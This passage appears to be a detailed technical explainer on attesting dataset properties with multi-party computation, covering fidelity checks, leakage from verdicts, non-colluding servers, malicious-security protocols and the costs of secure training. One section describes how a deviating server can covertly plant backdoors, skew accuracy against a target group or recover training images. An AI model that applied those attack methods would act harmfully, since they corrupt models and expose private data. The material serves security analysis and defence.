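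The verifier can close this gap by fixing the training settings and having the servers generate the initial weights from a random seed that the prover cannot choose. This is harder for a model that builds on an existing network, as the hand X-ray model does. The images used to train the existing network are not in the prover's dataset, so the property check does not count them.

### Comparing the original model with the new one

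After step 5 there are two models. The prover trained one before the attestation, and the servers trained the other. If the prover wants approval for its original model, the verifier needs to know that the two are the same. Duddu and colleagues assume that the prover discloses its training settings so that the servers can produce a "perfectly equivalent" model. They propose to confirm this with a fidelity check, which tests whether both models give equal outputs on arbitrary inputs.

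Testing two models on a finite number of inputs cannot prove that they are equal. If the models disagree on 1% of X-rays, a test on 100 randomly chosen images has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of missing every disagreement. With 300 images, the chance falls to about 5%. Random testing can therefore rule out frequent disagreement on ordinary X-rays, but it is of little use against a prover who has made the models behave differently on rare or unusual images.

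The verifier holds both sets of weights and could try to prove from them that the two networks behave the same, but this is hard. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) showed that deciding whether two networks' outputs ever differ by a given amount is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) repaired a gap in that proof and extended the result to deciding whether two networks ever choose different classes. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, though small networks may be manageable.

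The two models will almost never be equal, even if the prover is honest. Choi and colleagues note that hardware noise makes ordinary training on the same data produce slightly different weights each time. Secure training adds much larger differences. The fixed-point version of the X-ray model's learning rate is 0.7% too high, and every truncation adds a rounding error. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even extremely small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. Rare truncation failures do more damage. *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020) describes how a failure during a weight update replaces the weight with a random number, and the training cannot recover.

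A fidelity check that requires equal outputs would therefore reject honest provers. Duddu and colleagues say their cryptographic attestation has zero false acceptances and zero false rejections, but this can only apply to the property check and the securely trained model, not to a comparison with the original model. Allowing small differences in outputs would help dishonest provers as well as honest ones. Two models trained for the same task, one on 30% female patients and the other on 50%, may well agree on most images, and then the check could not show which dataset produced the original.

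This difficulty disappears if the verifier approves or buys the securely trained model and ignores the original. Researchers on secure training usually treat the securely trained model as the product. *QUOTIENT* (2019) reported only a small loss of accuracy compared with floating-point training, and the genome study found no measurable loss with 12 binary digits after the point. But the prover then has to replace a model it may already have tested and sold, and repeat those tests on the new one. The five steps also give the new model only to the verifier, so the servers would have to send their shares of the weights to the prover as well. If the prover later fine-tunes the model on its own, the attestation no longer covers the result.

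### What a pass does not prove

Passing the check does not prove that the attribute labels are true. In Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's example of a car that reports its speed, the servers can reject 100,000 km/h but not a false 60 km/h. For the hand X-rays, false labels for the patients' sex would not affect the model, because training never uses the column that the property check adds up. In the census data that Duddu and colleagues also used, sex is one of the network's inputs, so false labels would at least alter the data from which the model learns.

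A pass also does not prove that the data are authentic. The servers count records, so a prover could copy one woman's X-ray 400 times or add blank images labelled "female". The model would train on these records too, but would learn little about women's hands from them. Chang and colleagues say that distribution tests also miss poisoning, in which an attacker makes small changes to the inputs to corrupt the model. Newer certification methods have not solved the authenticity problem. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proves claims about how well a model generalises, assumes that trusted data sources, outside authentication or additional proofs guarantee the dataset. It excludes forged data from the attacks it considers. For X-rays, the hospitals could sign each image and its label when they create them, and the servers would have to check the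 signatures without seeing the records.

A pass also doesn't prove that the model is fair. Duddu and colleagues cite evidence that biased datasets tend to produce less equitable models, but later experiments show that this depends on the task. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models for chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, each on 11 datasets of equal size in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100%. The chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. The skin-image model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source. Alloula and colleagues also cite two studies in which performance on women's medical images stayed flat, or sometimes fell, as the share of women rose.

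The proposed explanation is how strongly the original model already separates the groups in its internal representation of the data. If it hardly separates them, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. Requiring 50% of the training data to come from one group could therefore be vital for one model and pointless for another. Measuring this separation can help predict whether a group's proportion will matter, but the original model's accuracy on each group was not a reliable guide.

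### What the verdict and the model reveal

The verdict is a single bit that depends on the confidential data, so a verifier who can request many verdicts can learn much more. Chang and colleagues describe an organisation that asks whether the mean of another's data is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until the answer is yes. "At least" rules make the search faster because each verdict can halve the remaining range. With 1,000 X-rays, ten verdicts are enough to find the exact number of female patients.

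Two verdicts together can reveal information about one patient. Suppose exactly 500 of 1,000 patients are female, the rule is "at least half", and one patient withdraws. The next attestation fails if that patient is a woman, because 2 · 499 − 999 = −1, and passes if the patient is a man. A verifier who knows who withdrew, and that exactly half the patients were female before, can therefore infer that patient's sex.

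Chang and colleagues suggest limiting the number of tests or allowing only those on an agreed list. Another approach is differential privacy, which adds randomness so that one person's record has little effect on the result. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) applies it to a related problem. A verifier uses its own confidential sample to check an untrusted prover's claim about a population, and the decision to accept or reject can leak information about the sample. But randomising the verdict of the property check would introduce false acceptances and false rejections, which the check otherwise avoids.

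The model reveals more about the training data than the verdict does, because its weights carry traces of that data. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy to the training, which can make the model less accurate. They also note that the verifier does not need the original model's weights for the cryptographic attestation. In principle, the servers could send the verifier only the verdict and return the new model to the prover. The verifier would then need another way to recognise that model later, such as a commitment to its weights.

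## The trust assumptions: servers that follow the protocol and do not collude

The 2024 scheme needs two parties to hold the shares, and the prover and the verifier could in principle do this themselves, without outside servers. Duddu and colleagues rule this out for semi-honest protocols because the prover could cheat in a single step. Suppose the verdict v is one bit, which the prover and the verifier hold as shares v₁ and v₂ with v = v₁ XOR v₂. The prover knows its own data and the required value, so it knows whether it is going to fail. If it is, it sends 1 XOR v₁ at the end instead of v₁. The verifier then computes

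(1 XOR v₁) XOR v₂ = 1 XOR v,

and a fail becomes a pass. A share looks random whether or not the prover has flipped it, so the verifier has no way to notice.

A protocol secure against malicious parties would detect a flipped share. *VerifyML* (2022) uses one to check a model's fairness, so the verifier can catch a model holder who deviates from the protocol. Duddu and colleagues considered such protocols too resource-intensive for their purpose and instead gave the computation to two outside servers, so the prover never holds a share it could flip.

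But each server now holds a share of the verdict, as the prover would have, and could flip the verdict in the same way. The prover's data stays secret as long as one server keeps its shares private, but the verifier can rely on the result only if both servers follow the protocol. Splitting the work between two companies therefore makes a leak less likely but requires the verifier to trust two companies instead of one.

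### If the servers pool their shares

Two servers that pool their shares can recover the whole dataset with one addition per number, and they can recover the trained model the same way. They would do this outside the protocol, so its messages would not change and neither the prover nor the verifier would notice. The shares can still be combined years after the attestation unless at least one server has deleted its copy, and the prover cannot check that it has. A thief who copies the shares from both companies can also recover the data, even if the companies never collude.

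CrypTen also works with more than two servers. Knott and colleagues prove that the data stay secret even if all but one of the servers pool what they see, provided that every server follows the protocol. A prover could therefore insist on a third or fourth company, but each additional company would add communication and could also falsify the result.

### If one server deviates

A single server can decide the outcome of the property check without knowing anything about the data. Suppose a dataset has five X-rays, all from male patients, and the rule is that at least half must come from female patients. The count of X-rays from female patients is 0, and 2 · 0 − 5 = −5 is negative, so the dataset should fail. If the first server adds 5 to its share of the count, the servers compute 2 · 5 − 5 = 5 and the dataset passes. Under an "at least" rule, adding the number of records always produces a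 pass, and subtracting it always produces a fail. The test that every entry is a bit does not catch this, because the servers run it before they add up the entries.

Training gives a deviating server many more opportunities. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that adds a number ε of its choice to its share whenever the servers multiply two secret numbers x and y, so that the result is xy + ε. The server does not know x, y or the result, but it can still force a comparison to come out a certain way by adding a huge number to the input, or reverse the outcome by adding 1 in the last step of the Boolean circuit. Jagielski and colleagues used such errors to shift the gradient by a fixed amount, set most of it to zero or make it much larger.

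They used the shifts to plant backdoors, which make a model misclassify inputs that carry a certain mark. The attacker first trains a model on similar data and computes the gradient that a set of poisoned examples would produce. It then adds this gradient to the secret one during the joint training. In logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, nearly every marked input was misclassified, while average accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most 2.3%. This method fails for neural networks, because two networks that do the same job can have very different weights. There, the attacker instead makes a single neuron respond only to the mark, which lowered accuracy by at most 4%. A verifier who tests the model on ordinary X-rays would probably not notice either attack.

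Another attack could undermine a property attestation by reducing a model's accuracy more for one group than for others. Jagielski and colleagues trained a network on census records from five American states and had the attacker target the records from California. When the attacker distorted those records' gradients, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points for Californians and 2.7 points for people from the other states. When it set the gradients to zero instead, accuracy fell by 3.6 and 2.9 points, respectively. The attacker has to know which records to target, and an honest prover's shares would not reveal that. But a dishonest prover knows the order of its own records. With one server's help, it could pass the property check with a dataset balanced between men and women, then have the server cancel the effect of the women's records during training.

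A server that deviates from the protocol can also break secrecy, even if the other server never reveals a share. Jagielski and colleagues made the gradient of one training image 10,000 times larger in the last training step, so that it dominated the model's weights. They could then recover the image from the weights, with an average error of 1.7% of the brightness range for logistic regression and 3.6% for a neural network. The attack reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing. Smaller distortions are harder to notice and still help an attacker find out whose records were in the training data. For one dataset, the proportion of training records that the attacker could identify rose from 3% to 76%, with one false alarm per thousand records outside the training data. In the 2024 scheme, only the verifier receives the final weights, so a server would need the verifier's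 help to benefit from these attacks.

Jagielski and colleagues simulated these attacks on small models with ordinary floating-point numbers, rather than running them in a real MPC system. But the attacks rely only on errors that a server could introduce in nearly all semi-honest protocols, so the results are probably a fair guide. The attacks weaken a common defence of semi-honest protocols, that an established company would not risk its reputation by cheating, because that defence assumes somebody would find out.

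### The dealer is a third party

A dealer that makes the Beaver triples receives no data, but it knows every mask. In the earlier example, the servers multiplied 7 by 3 and opened d = x − a = 2. If the dealer tells one server that a was 5, that server can compute x = 2 + 5 = 7. The test that every entry is a bit takes one multiplication per patient, so one server and the dealer could together learn every patient's sex. Training would expose the rest of the data in the same way. The dealer can also corrupt the result on its own. If it hands out shares of c = 11 instead of 10, the servers get 22 instead of 21 without detecting the error.

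Knott and colleagues chose a dealer for CrypTen for efficiency and planned to add versions that work without one. CrypTen's code lets the user choose the source of the triples. A launcher excerpted in Snyk's *How to use the crypten.mpc function in crypten* starts a separate process for the third party only when the setting requires it. Duddu and colleagues do not say which setting they used, and their protocol names only a prover, a verifier and two servers. The choice matters little for an experiment on speed. In a real attestation, either a third party has to make the triples or the servers have to make them jointly, because a server that made them alone would know all the masks and could uncover whatever the servers multiply.

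Two servers can make a triple without a dealer if each draws its own shares of a and b. They then need each other only for the mixed terms of the product ab, which are a₁b₂ and a₂b₁. For a₁b₂, the first server encrypts a₁ and sends it to the second. The second server multiplies the encrypted number by b₂, subtracts a random number r and sends the result back. The first server decrypts a₁b₂ − r and the second keeps r, so they now hold shares of the term. They do the same for a₂b₁. *ORQ* (2025), which presents a system for analysing private data, describes making triples for ordinary integer arithmetic as resource-intensive. *SoK* (2025), a survey of MPC protocols, points out that a malicious server could plant errors in the triples, so the servers also have to test them if either server might be malicious.

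In *TaaS*, Smart and Tanguy (2019) proposed a compromise in which several cloud companies jointly act as the dealer. The companies generate the triples with their own MPC protocol, and the servers choose which companies to use when the computation starts. This avoids relying on one dealer but involves more companies. Recent work on secure training still tends to assume a single trustworthy dealer. Xie and colleagues, for example, assume one and exclude attacks in which parties deviate from the protocol.

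### Reasons to trust the servers, and reasons for doubt

Duddu and colleagues suggest having two different companies run the servers. Data protection law would require each company to protect the data it holds, so the two could not legally share it. They also argue that the companies have no incentive to cheat, and that semi-honest security is often enough in practice.

The legal duty deters companies from pooling patient records, since a company that does so risks a penalty. But it can be penalized only if the pooling is discovered, and pooling leaves no trace in the protocol. Data protection law also covers only personal data, so a prover whose training set consists of product photographs would have to rely on a contract.

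Whether the servers have a stake in the result depends on who pays them. The prover is the obvious party to pay because it wants the approval, but a company that earns its fees from provers has a reason to keep them happy. If the verifier pays, the prover has to entrust its data to companies working for the verifier. If each side names one server, the data is safe as long as the prover's server keeps its shares to itself. However, the prover's server could flip the verdict, just as the prover could have done without any outside servers.

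Two companies can also be less independent than they look. IACR conference slides on Prio, the system for collecting statistics from many devices, list the risks of keeping sensitive data on a single server: attackers steal it, insiders abuse it or governments snoop on it. With two servers, an attacker has to succeed twice. But if both companies are in the same country, one court may be able to order both to hand over their shares. If both rent machines from the same cloud provider, that provider may have access to both sets of shares. If both run the same software, a flaw or a malicious update could leak both sets at once. Servers in different countries, on different clouds and with separately written software would be safer, though the distance between them would delay every communication round.

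### The two servers behind Firefox

Duddu and colleagues cite a 2019 test by Mozilla as a practical deployment of non-colluding servers. Mozilla wanted to count the websites on which each of its tracker-blocking rules was active, without learning which sites individual people visited. It used Prio, which requires two independent parties, but ran both servers itself and acknowledged that the test did not meet this requirement.

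Mozilla later found an independent partner. *Built for Privacy* (2023) announced that Mozilla had engaged Divvi Up, a service of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt. Each browser splits its measurement into two shares and sends one to Divvi Up and the other to a server that Mozilla runs. Both servers return partial sums to Mozilla. Because Mozilla runs one of the servers and also receives the statistics, the secrecy of the measurements depends on ISRG. Property attestation could copy this by letting the verifier run one of the servers. Duddu and colleagues already assume that the verifier follows the protocol, so their scheme would then need only one outside company. The verifier would have less to fear from a false pass, but only one independent company would be protecting the prover's data.

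In *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, Jones and Geoghegan (2026) report that ISRG's MPC service, Divvi Up, has processed more than 4.5 billion measurements in over three years, with peaks above 450 million a week. They say the hardest barrier was finding an independent operator for the second server, which stopped most would-be users of MPC. When ISRG first offered the service, it ran one server and left customers to find an operator for the other.

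An independent operator also needs funding. ISRG developed the service with money from Google and Facebook, and later from the Internet Society Foundation. A nonprofit with several backers has less reason to please any one customer than a company that depends on fees. But nobody has set up a comparable institution for checking training data, and it isn't clear who would pay for one.

These statistics also take very little computation. The servers compute only sums, counts and histograms, and Jones and Geoghegan attribute the system's speed to this restriction. *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026) estimates that running one server on Amazon's cloud costs about $2,000 a month for 100 million measurements a week, or less than five dollars per million measurements. A property check that counts female patients is the same kind of computation, so Firefox is good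 evidence that two organisations could run one. It is much weaker evidence for secure training, which moved hundreds of gigabytes or more in each of the 2024 experiments.

The motives also differ. A single Firefox user has little to gain from corrupting a server that adds up millions of measurements, but a company whose medical model is about to fail an attestation may have much to gain. It needs the cooperation of only one of the two operators to get a false pass.

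### Protocols that catch a cheating server

Protocols with malicious security include checks that detect a server deviating from the protocol, so they don't need to assume that the servers follow it. The SPDZ family of protocols, for example, adds an authentication tag to every shared number. The servers hold shares of a secret key α that neither knows, and for each number x they also hold shares of its tag, αx.

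Suppose the servers work modulo the prime 997, the key is 123 and x is 7, so the tag is 7 · 123 = 861. If a server adds 1 to its share of x, x becomes 8, which should have the tag 8 · 123 = 984. To hide the change, the server would also have to add 123 to its share of the tag, but it does not know the key and has one chance in 997 of guessing it. With a 64-bit prime, the chance is about one in 10¹⁹. When the servers open a number, they use their shares to check that its tag equals the key times the number, and they stop if it does not.

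Adding two numbers still takes no messages, because the tag of a sum is the sum of the tags. The triples used for multiplication also need tags, which makes them more work to prepare. The modulus matters here too. If it is 1,000 and the key α is even, a server could add 500 to a number without changing the correct tag, because 500α is a multiple of 1,000. Powers of two cause the same difficulty, and a later protocol, SPDZ2k, extends the method to them.

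Tags protect both the data and the result as long as one server is honest. The prover and the verifier can therefore name one server each, because the prover's server could no longer flip the verdict unnoticed. They could even do without outside servers if they accepted the overhead. Tags do not prevent collusion, since two servers that pool their shares also recover the key.

A server can sabotage the attestation by making a check fail, which leaves everyone without a result. In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) accept this risk for training but not for audits, because a party that could stop an audit anonymously could avoid being held accountable. They therefore require the audit protocol to identify whoever caused the failure to the other computing parties, though outsiders might not learn who it was. They found that protocols which also prove it to outsiders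 have prohibitive overhead. In a property attestation with outside servers, the prover and the verifier are both outsiders, so they could know that the computation had failed without knowing which server to replace.

### More servers instead of tags

Giving three or four servers redundant shares is another way to detect cheating, usually with lower overhead. It requires an honest majority, so at most one server may be malicious. With three servers, the prover splits each number into three shares, x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and gives each server a different two of them, so no single server can recover x. When the servers reveal x, each receives its missing share from both of the others, so if one of them sends a false value, the two copies differ.

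This arrangement also makes the dealer unnecessary. The product xy expands into nine terms such as x₁y₂, and for every term some server holds both factors, so the servers can compute all nine without Beaver triples. With three servers, only one can compute x₁y₂, and the others need a further check that it did so correctly. With four servers and four shares, each server lacks only one share, so each term can be computed by at least two servers, which can compare their results directly.

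The three-server design carries a greater risk of collusion, because any two of its servers hold all three shares between them and can recover the data. It has three such pairs, compared with one in the two-server design and six in the four-server version. A prover mainly worried about a leak may prefer two servers with tags, while a verifier mainly worried about a false pass may accept three or four.

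### The cost of malicious security

Malicious security with two servers increases communication more than running time. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) compares two standard protocols for checking, on secret shares, whether small changes to an input could alter a network's answer. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the semi-honest protocol took 183 seconds and moved 1.26 terabytes. The maliciously secure protocol, SPDZ2k, took about 3.2 times as long (586 seconds) and moved about 8.7 times as much data (10.88 terabytes). These figures exclude the extra work of preparing triples with tags.

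Other estimates are of the same order. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) puts the gap between protocols that tolerate a malicious majority and protocols with weaker guarantees at about a factor of ten. Its solution adds a semi-honest helper to the malicious parties, so everyone must again trust an outsider to follow the protocol.

The overhead is smaller with an honest majority. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) compares six protocol settings for averaging models that a fleet of vehicles has trained separately. The fastest semi-honest protocols finished in about 30 seconds, and a protocol with malicious security and an honest majority had overhead that the paper describes as moderate. The vehicles could do much of the extra work while parked, because it comes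 before the averaging. Averaging is far simpler than training, but honest-majority systems also exist for training. Knott and colleagues mention Falcon, a three-server system with malicious security that can train image classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG.

The choice of protocol can affect running time and communication more than the level of security does. The robustness check that took 183 seconds with a general semi-honest protocol took 4.3 seconds with one designed for the task, and communication fell from 1.26 terabytes to 113 megabytes. A specialised protocol with malicious security might therefore be faster than a general semi-honest one, although nobody has yet built one for this task.

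None of these comparisons measures training, but they allow a rough estimate for the 2024 scheme. The property check moved about 10 megabytes in the 2024 experiments, so 8.7 times as much would still be less than 100 megabytes. Secure training moved between 229 gigabytes and 1.4 terabytes, depending on the dataset, and the same factor would raise this to between 2 and 12.5 terabytes. Two servers could easily handle the extra communication if malicious security covered only the property check. But a server could then still corrupt the training, so the verifier would have solid proof about the dataset but would have to trust the servers about how they trained the model.

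## How a neural network is trained on secret shares

Training accounts for almost all the communication in the 2024 scheme, and one training step of a small network shows why. In their census experiment, Duddu and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It has three hidden ReLU layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, and they trained it for 100 epochs with batches of 64 records and a learning rate of 0.01. They do not state the number of inputs or records, the loss, or the rule for updating the weights. The estimates below therefore assume 40 inputs, 32,000 records, one output, the standard logistic loss for yes-or-no predictions, and plain gradient descent.

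### One training step

The servers start with shares of a batch X, a matrix with 64 rows and 40 columns, and of the first layer's weights W, a matrix with 40 rows and 32 columns. The layer computes

Z = XW + b

A = ReLU(Z),

where b holds one constant for each unit. The product XW takes 64 · 40 · 32 = 81,920 multiplications of secret numbers. With one matrix-shaped Beaver triple, each server sends only its part of the masked entries of X and W. These are 2,560 + 1,280 = 3,840 numbers, or 31 kilobytes. Separate triples would take 1.3 megabytes. A matrix triple needs so much less because each entry of X takes part in 32 multiplications but needs only one mask.

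The servers can't make the same saving on the ReLU. Z has 64 · 32 = 2,048 entries, and the sign of each depends on the carries from adding its own two shares, so the servers have to make 2,048 separate comparisons. They then multiply each entry by its comparison bit, which keeps the positive entries and sets the negative ones to zero. With the bit circuit, each server sends 442 kilobytes for the comparisons, about 14 times as much as for the matrix product.

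The next two layers work the same way. The last layer produces a single number z for each record, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into an estimated probability that the person earns more than $50,000. For z = 2, the estimate is 88%.

Backpropagation then finds the gradient by working from the output back to the first layer. With a sigmoid and the logistic loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to z is the prediction minus the label. For a person who earns more than $50,000, it is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12. The servers can compute this difference from their shares without exchanging messages. They do not need the loss itself, so they avoid computing a logarithm. Knott and colleagues' method for logarithms uses four exponentials: one for the starting value and one in each of three iterations.

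For each layer, let D be the matrix of derivatives with respect to Z, and let A now stand for the layer's input. The servers compute

gradient of the weights = AᵀD / 64

derivatives for the layer before = (DWᵀ) ∘ M,

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and ∘ multiplies matching entries. M contains the slopes of the previous layer's ReLUs, which are 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. As *TL++* (2026), a design for training across several organisations, points out, these slopes depend on the combined value, so neither server can read them from its own share. But they are the same bits that the servers computed in the forward pass. If the servers keep their shares of those bits, the backward pass needs no new comparisons.

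Finally, each server multiplies its share of the gradient by the public learning rate and subtracts the result from its share of the weights. The servers exchange no messages in this step.

The table gives totals for the whole step, counting a comparison as seven rounds and 216 bytes per server. The totals exclude what the dealer sends beforehand, and actual software may send more.

| Operation | Multiplications | Comparisons | Rounds | Kilobytes each server sends |
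|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward matrix products | 123,392 | 0 | 4 | 65 |
| ReLUs | 3,584 | 3,584 | 24 | 831 |
| Sigmoid | 1,024 | 64 | 23 | 26 |
| Prediction minus label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backward matrix products | 164,864 | 0 | 4 | 96 |
| Multiplying by the ReLU slopes | 3,584 | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Weight update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (rounded) | 296,448 | 3,648 | 58 | 1,076 |

The step has about 80 times as many multiplications as comparisons, yet the comparisons in the ReLUs make up 774 of the 1,076 kilobytes.

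Doubling the width of every hidden layer would double the ReLU comparisons but leave the number of rounds per step at 58, because the servers send the messages for all units of a layer together. Another hidden layer would add 11 rounds per step, nine in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The number of steps affects the total number of rounds far more. With 32,000 records, an epoch has 500 steps and the full training has 50,000, which makes 2.9 million rounds. If a message takes 20 milliseconds to travel between the servers, they would spend about 16 hours waiting for messages.

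Larger batches reduce the waiting because the number of rounds in a step does not depend on the batch size. Batches of 640 records would need a tenth as many steps and rounds per epoch, but training would proceed differently and might need more epochs. Memory also limits the savings, because CrypTen switches to an adder that needs less memory but more rounds when a graphics processor (GPU) runs out of memory.

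### Exponentials, reciprocals and square roots

The servers can only add, multiply and compare, so they have to approximate the sigmoid. Knott and colleagues start with the exponential and use

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/2ⁿ)^(2ⁿ),

which takes one division by a public number and n squarings. A polynomial would be less suitable because exponentials grow much faster than polynomials, so a wide range of inputs would need a polynomial of very high degree. Squaring a shared number takes one round and half the data of an ordinary multiplication, because the servers mask and open one number instead of two.

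For z = 2, the servers need e⁻². With n = 8 they start from 1 − 2/256, which is 0.9922, and square it eight times:

0.9922 → 0.9844 → 0.9691 → 0.9392 → 0.8821 → 0.7780 → 0.6053 → 0.3664 → 0.1343.

The correct value is 0.1353. More squarings would make the formula more accurate but not necessarily the computed result, because each squaring doubles the relative error from fixed-point rounding. Over 16 squarings, an initial error of half the smallest encodable step could grow to about 50%.

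The servers now add 1 and need the reciprocal of d = 1.1343. Newton's iteration improves a guess y with

new y = y(2 − d·y).

If the guess is off by 10%, the next is off by 1% and the one after that by 0.01%. For the sigmoid, CrypTen starts at 0.75, which gives

0.75 → 0.8620 → 0.8812 → 0.8816.

The correct sigmoid of 2 is 0.8808, and nearly all of the remaining error comes from the exponential. Each Newton step takes two rounds, one for d·y and one for the product with y.

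The starting value of 0.75 works because CrypTen always computes the sigmoid of |z|, which lies between 0.5 and 1. If z is negative, it then subtracts the result from 1. The 23 rounds listed in the table for the sigmoid consist of seven for the sign of z, one for |z|, eight for squaring, six for three Newton steps and one for choosing between the two results.

A reciprocal is harder to compute when the servers know less about the number. Newton's iteration diverges if the first guess is more than twice the correct answer. CrypTen's general starting formula is 3e^(0.5−x) + 0.003, which requires computing an exponential and fails for x above about 667. At x = 1,000, for example, the guess is 0.003, three times the correct answer. *Adam in Private* (Attrapadung, Hamada and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by first scaling the secret number into a narrow range. To invert 700, the servers could write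 it as 0.684 · 2¹⁰, invert 0.684 and divide by 2¹⁰, without learning which power of two they used.

For square roots, the usual Newton iteration contains a division, so CrypTen computes 1/√x instead, with

new y = y(3 − x·y²)/2,

and multiplies the result by x if it needs √x. Each step takes three multiplications, which the servers can arrange in two rounds.

Keller and Sun (2021), in *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning*, instead compute eˣ by rewriting it as a power of two and splitting the exponent into a whole number and a fraction. For example, e⁻² = 2^(−2.885) = 2⁻³ · 2^(0.115) = 0.125 · 1.083 = 0.1353. The servers compute the whole-number power exactly from the exponent's bits and approximate the fractional power with a short polynomial. This is accurate over a wide range, but splitting the exponent into bits requires many of the same operations as a comparison.

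### Softmax, layer normalisation and Adam

The census network needs only one sigmoid per record. A network that chooses among several classes normally ends in a softmax, which turns the outputs x₁, …, x_K into probabilities:

softmax(x_i) = e^(x_i) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(x_K)).

Softmax turns the outputs 2, 1 and −1 into 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. CrypTen finds the largest output with a series of comparisons, then computes K exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal. This is tolerable for an image classifier because softmax runs once per image. Keller and Sun's exponential needs about 30% less communication than an earlier protocol, but this reduced the total communication for training by less than 1%.

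Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use a softmax in every attention layer to set how strongly each piece of the input influences every other piece. One image model that Knott and colleagues tested cuts a picture into 196 patches and has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so its softmaxes require 12 · 12 · 196², or about 5.5 million, exponentials per image. Knott and colleagues suggest that networks without attention would probably be much more efficient for secure image classification.

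Several systems replace the exponentials in the softmax with ReLUs. For example, the outputs 2, 1 and −1 become 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which takes three comparisons and one division. Keller and Sun found that this lowered the accuracy of simple networks too much to justify the reduction in computation.

Layer normalisation, which transformers also use throughout, subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The parties can compute the mean without exchanging messages, but the standard deviation requires messages to compute a square for every number and an inverse square root for every list.

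The Adam optimiser adds work to the weight update, which is free with plain gradient descent. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

learning rate · m / √v,

with a small constant to prevent division by zero. The averages use public constants, so updating them takes no messages. But at every step, each of the census network's 1,985 weights and constants needs a square, an inverse square root and a final multiplication. With three Newton steps, this comes to about 22,000 multiplications and eight rounds, plus whatever the starting guess takes. Precision is also a difficulty. With 16 binary digits after the point, the square of any gradient below about 0.0028 rounds to zero, and such gradients are common late in training.

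Adam can still be worthwhile because it usually needs fewer steps. Attrapadung and colleagues built precise protocols for division and square roots and ran Adam without simplifying it. On a standard handwritten-digit test, their network converged in one epoch, while two earlier systems that used plain gradient descent took 15.

### Why training is harder than prediction

Prediction takes only the forward pass. For the census network, the forward pass accounts for 51 of the 58 rounds and 922 of the 1,076 kilobytes, so computing the derivatives adds little. It adds more when the network contains softmax or layer normalisation, whose derivatives are not just 0 or 1. The servers also have to store every layer's results until the backward pass uses them.

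The main difficulty is that training steps must run one after another, because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. They therefore can't share rounds of communication, whereas a service making predictions for 50,000 batches can process many of them in the same rounds.

Training also makes the weights secret, unlike those of the drug predictor that Pentyala and colleagues built. A network's weights may start out public, but after the first update they depend on confidential data, so each matrix product from then on needs a triple.

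A mistake in the weights also affects every later training step rather than a single answer. The census network truncates about 12,000 numbers per step, or 600 million over the whole training. If those numbers averaged 1 in size, training would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one of the rare, very large truncation errors.

Small errors can do harm if they always go in the same direction. Suppose the gradient of a weight is 0.0005. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight should change by 0.000005, but the smallest step in the encoding is about 0.000015. Rounding to the nearest step gives zero every time. Over 50,000 such updates, the weight should change by 0.25 but does not change at all. Stochastic rounding avoids this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. Here the weight would change by a full step in about one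 update out of three.

Truncating the shares locally has a similar effect, because the last digit depends on the random shares. But *Orca* (Jawalkar, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) calls this method insecure, citing an earlier analysis, and offers the first secure protocol for stochastic truncation. It also reports that small image classifiers trained with local truncation did no better than random guessing. The one-in-four estimate for the census network may therefore overstate how well simple truncation works.

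Finally, when a network is trained on shares, the loss and all intermediate values stay hidden unless the parties agree to reveal them. Without that agreement, engineers cannot follow the loss and intervene when it jumps, the way they would in ordinary training. Knott and colleagues add that no single server can detect when a sum of shares has wrapped around wrongly. In an attestation, at least the prover has already trained a model on the same data and knows settings that work in ordinary arithmetic.

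### Designs for secure training

Systems for secure training differ in how many servers they use. SecureML, which Mohassel and Zhang introduced in 2017, uses two servers and plain gradient descent. ABY3, from 2018, uses three and requires an honest majority, so it can multiply without Beaver triples. Using three servers greatly reduces communication. In Keller and Sun's figures, one exponential takes 813 kilobits with two semi-honest servers that use homomorphic encryption instead of a dealer, and 16 kilobits with three semi-honest servers. With malicious security, the figures are about 122,000 and 323 kilobits. But with three servers, the prover has to accept a greater risk of collusion.

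Function secret sharing still uses two servers, but they send less data during training. In the census network, it would lower the traffic for the ReLU comparisons from 774 to 86 kilobytes per step and the number of rounds from 58 to 38. But the dealer would have to give each server about 180 gigabytes of keys, because the full training has 179 million ReLU comparisons and each server needs about a kilobyte of keys per comparison.

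Jawalkar and colleagues used GPUs to speed up the encryption steps in each comparison, then found that reading the keys from disk had become the bottleneck. They redesigned several protocols to make the keys up to five times smaller. *PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends function secret sharing to reciprocals, exponentials and softmax to fine-tune language models, changing only a small part of each model's weights.

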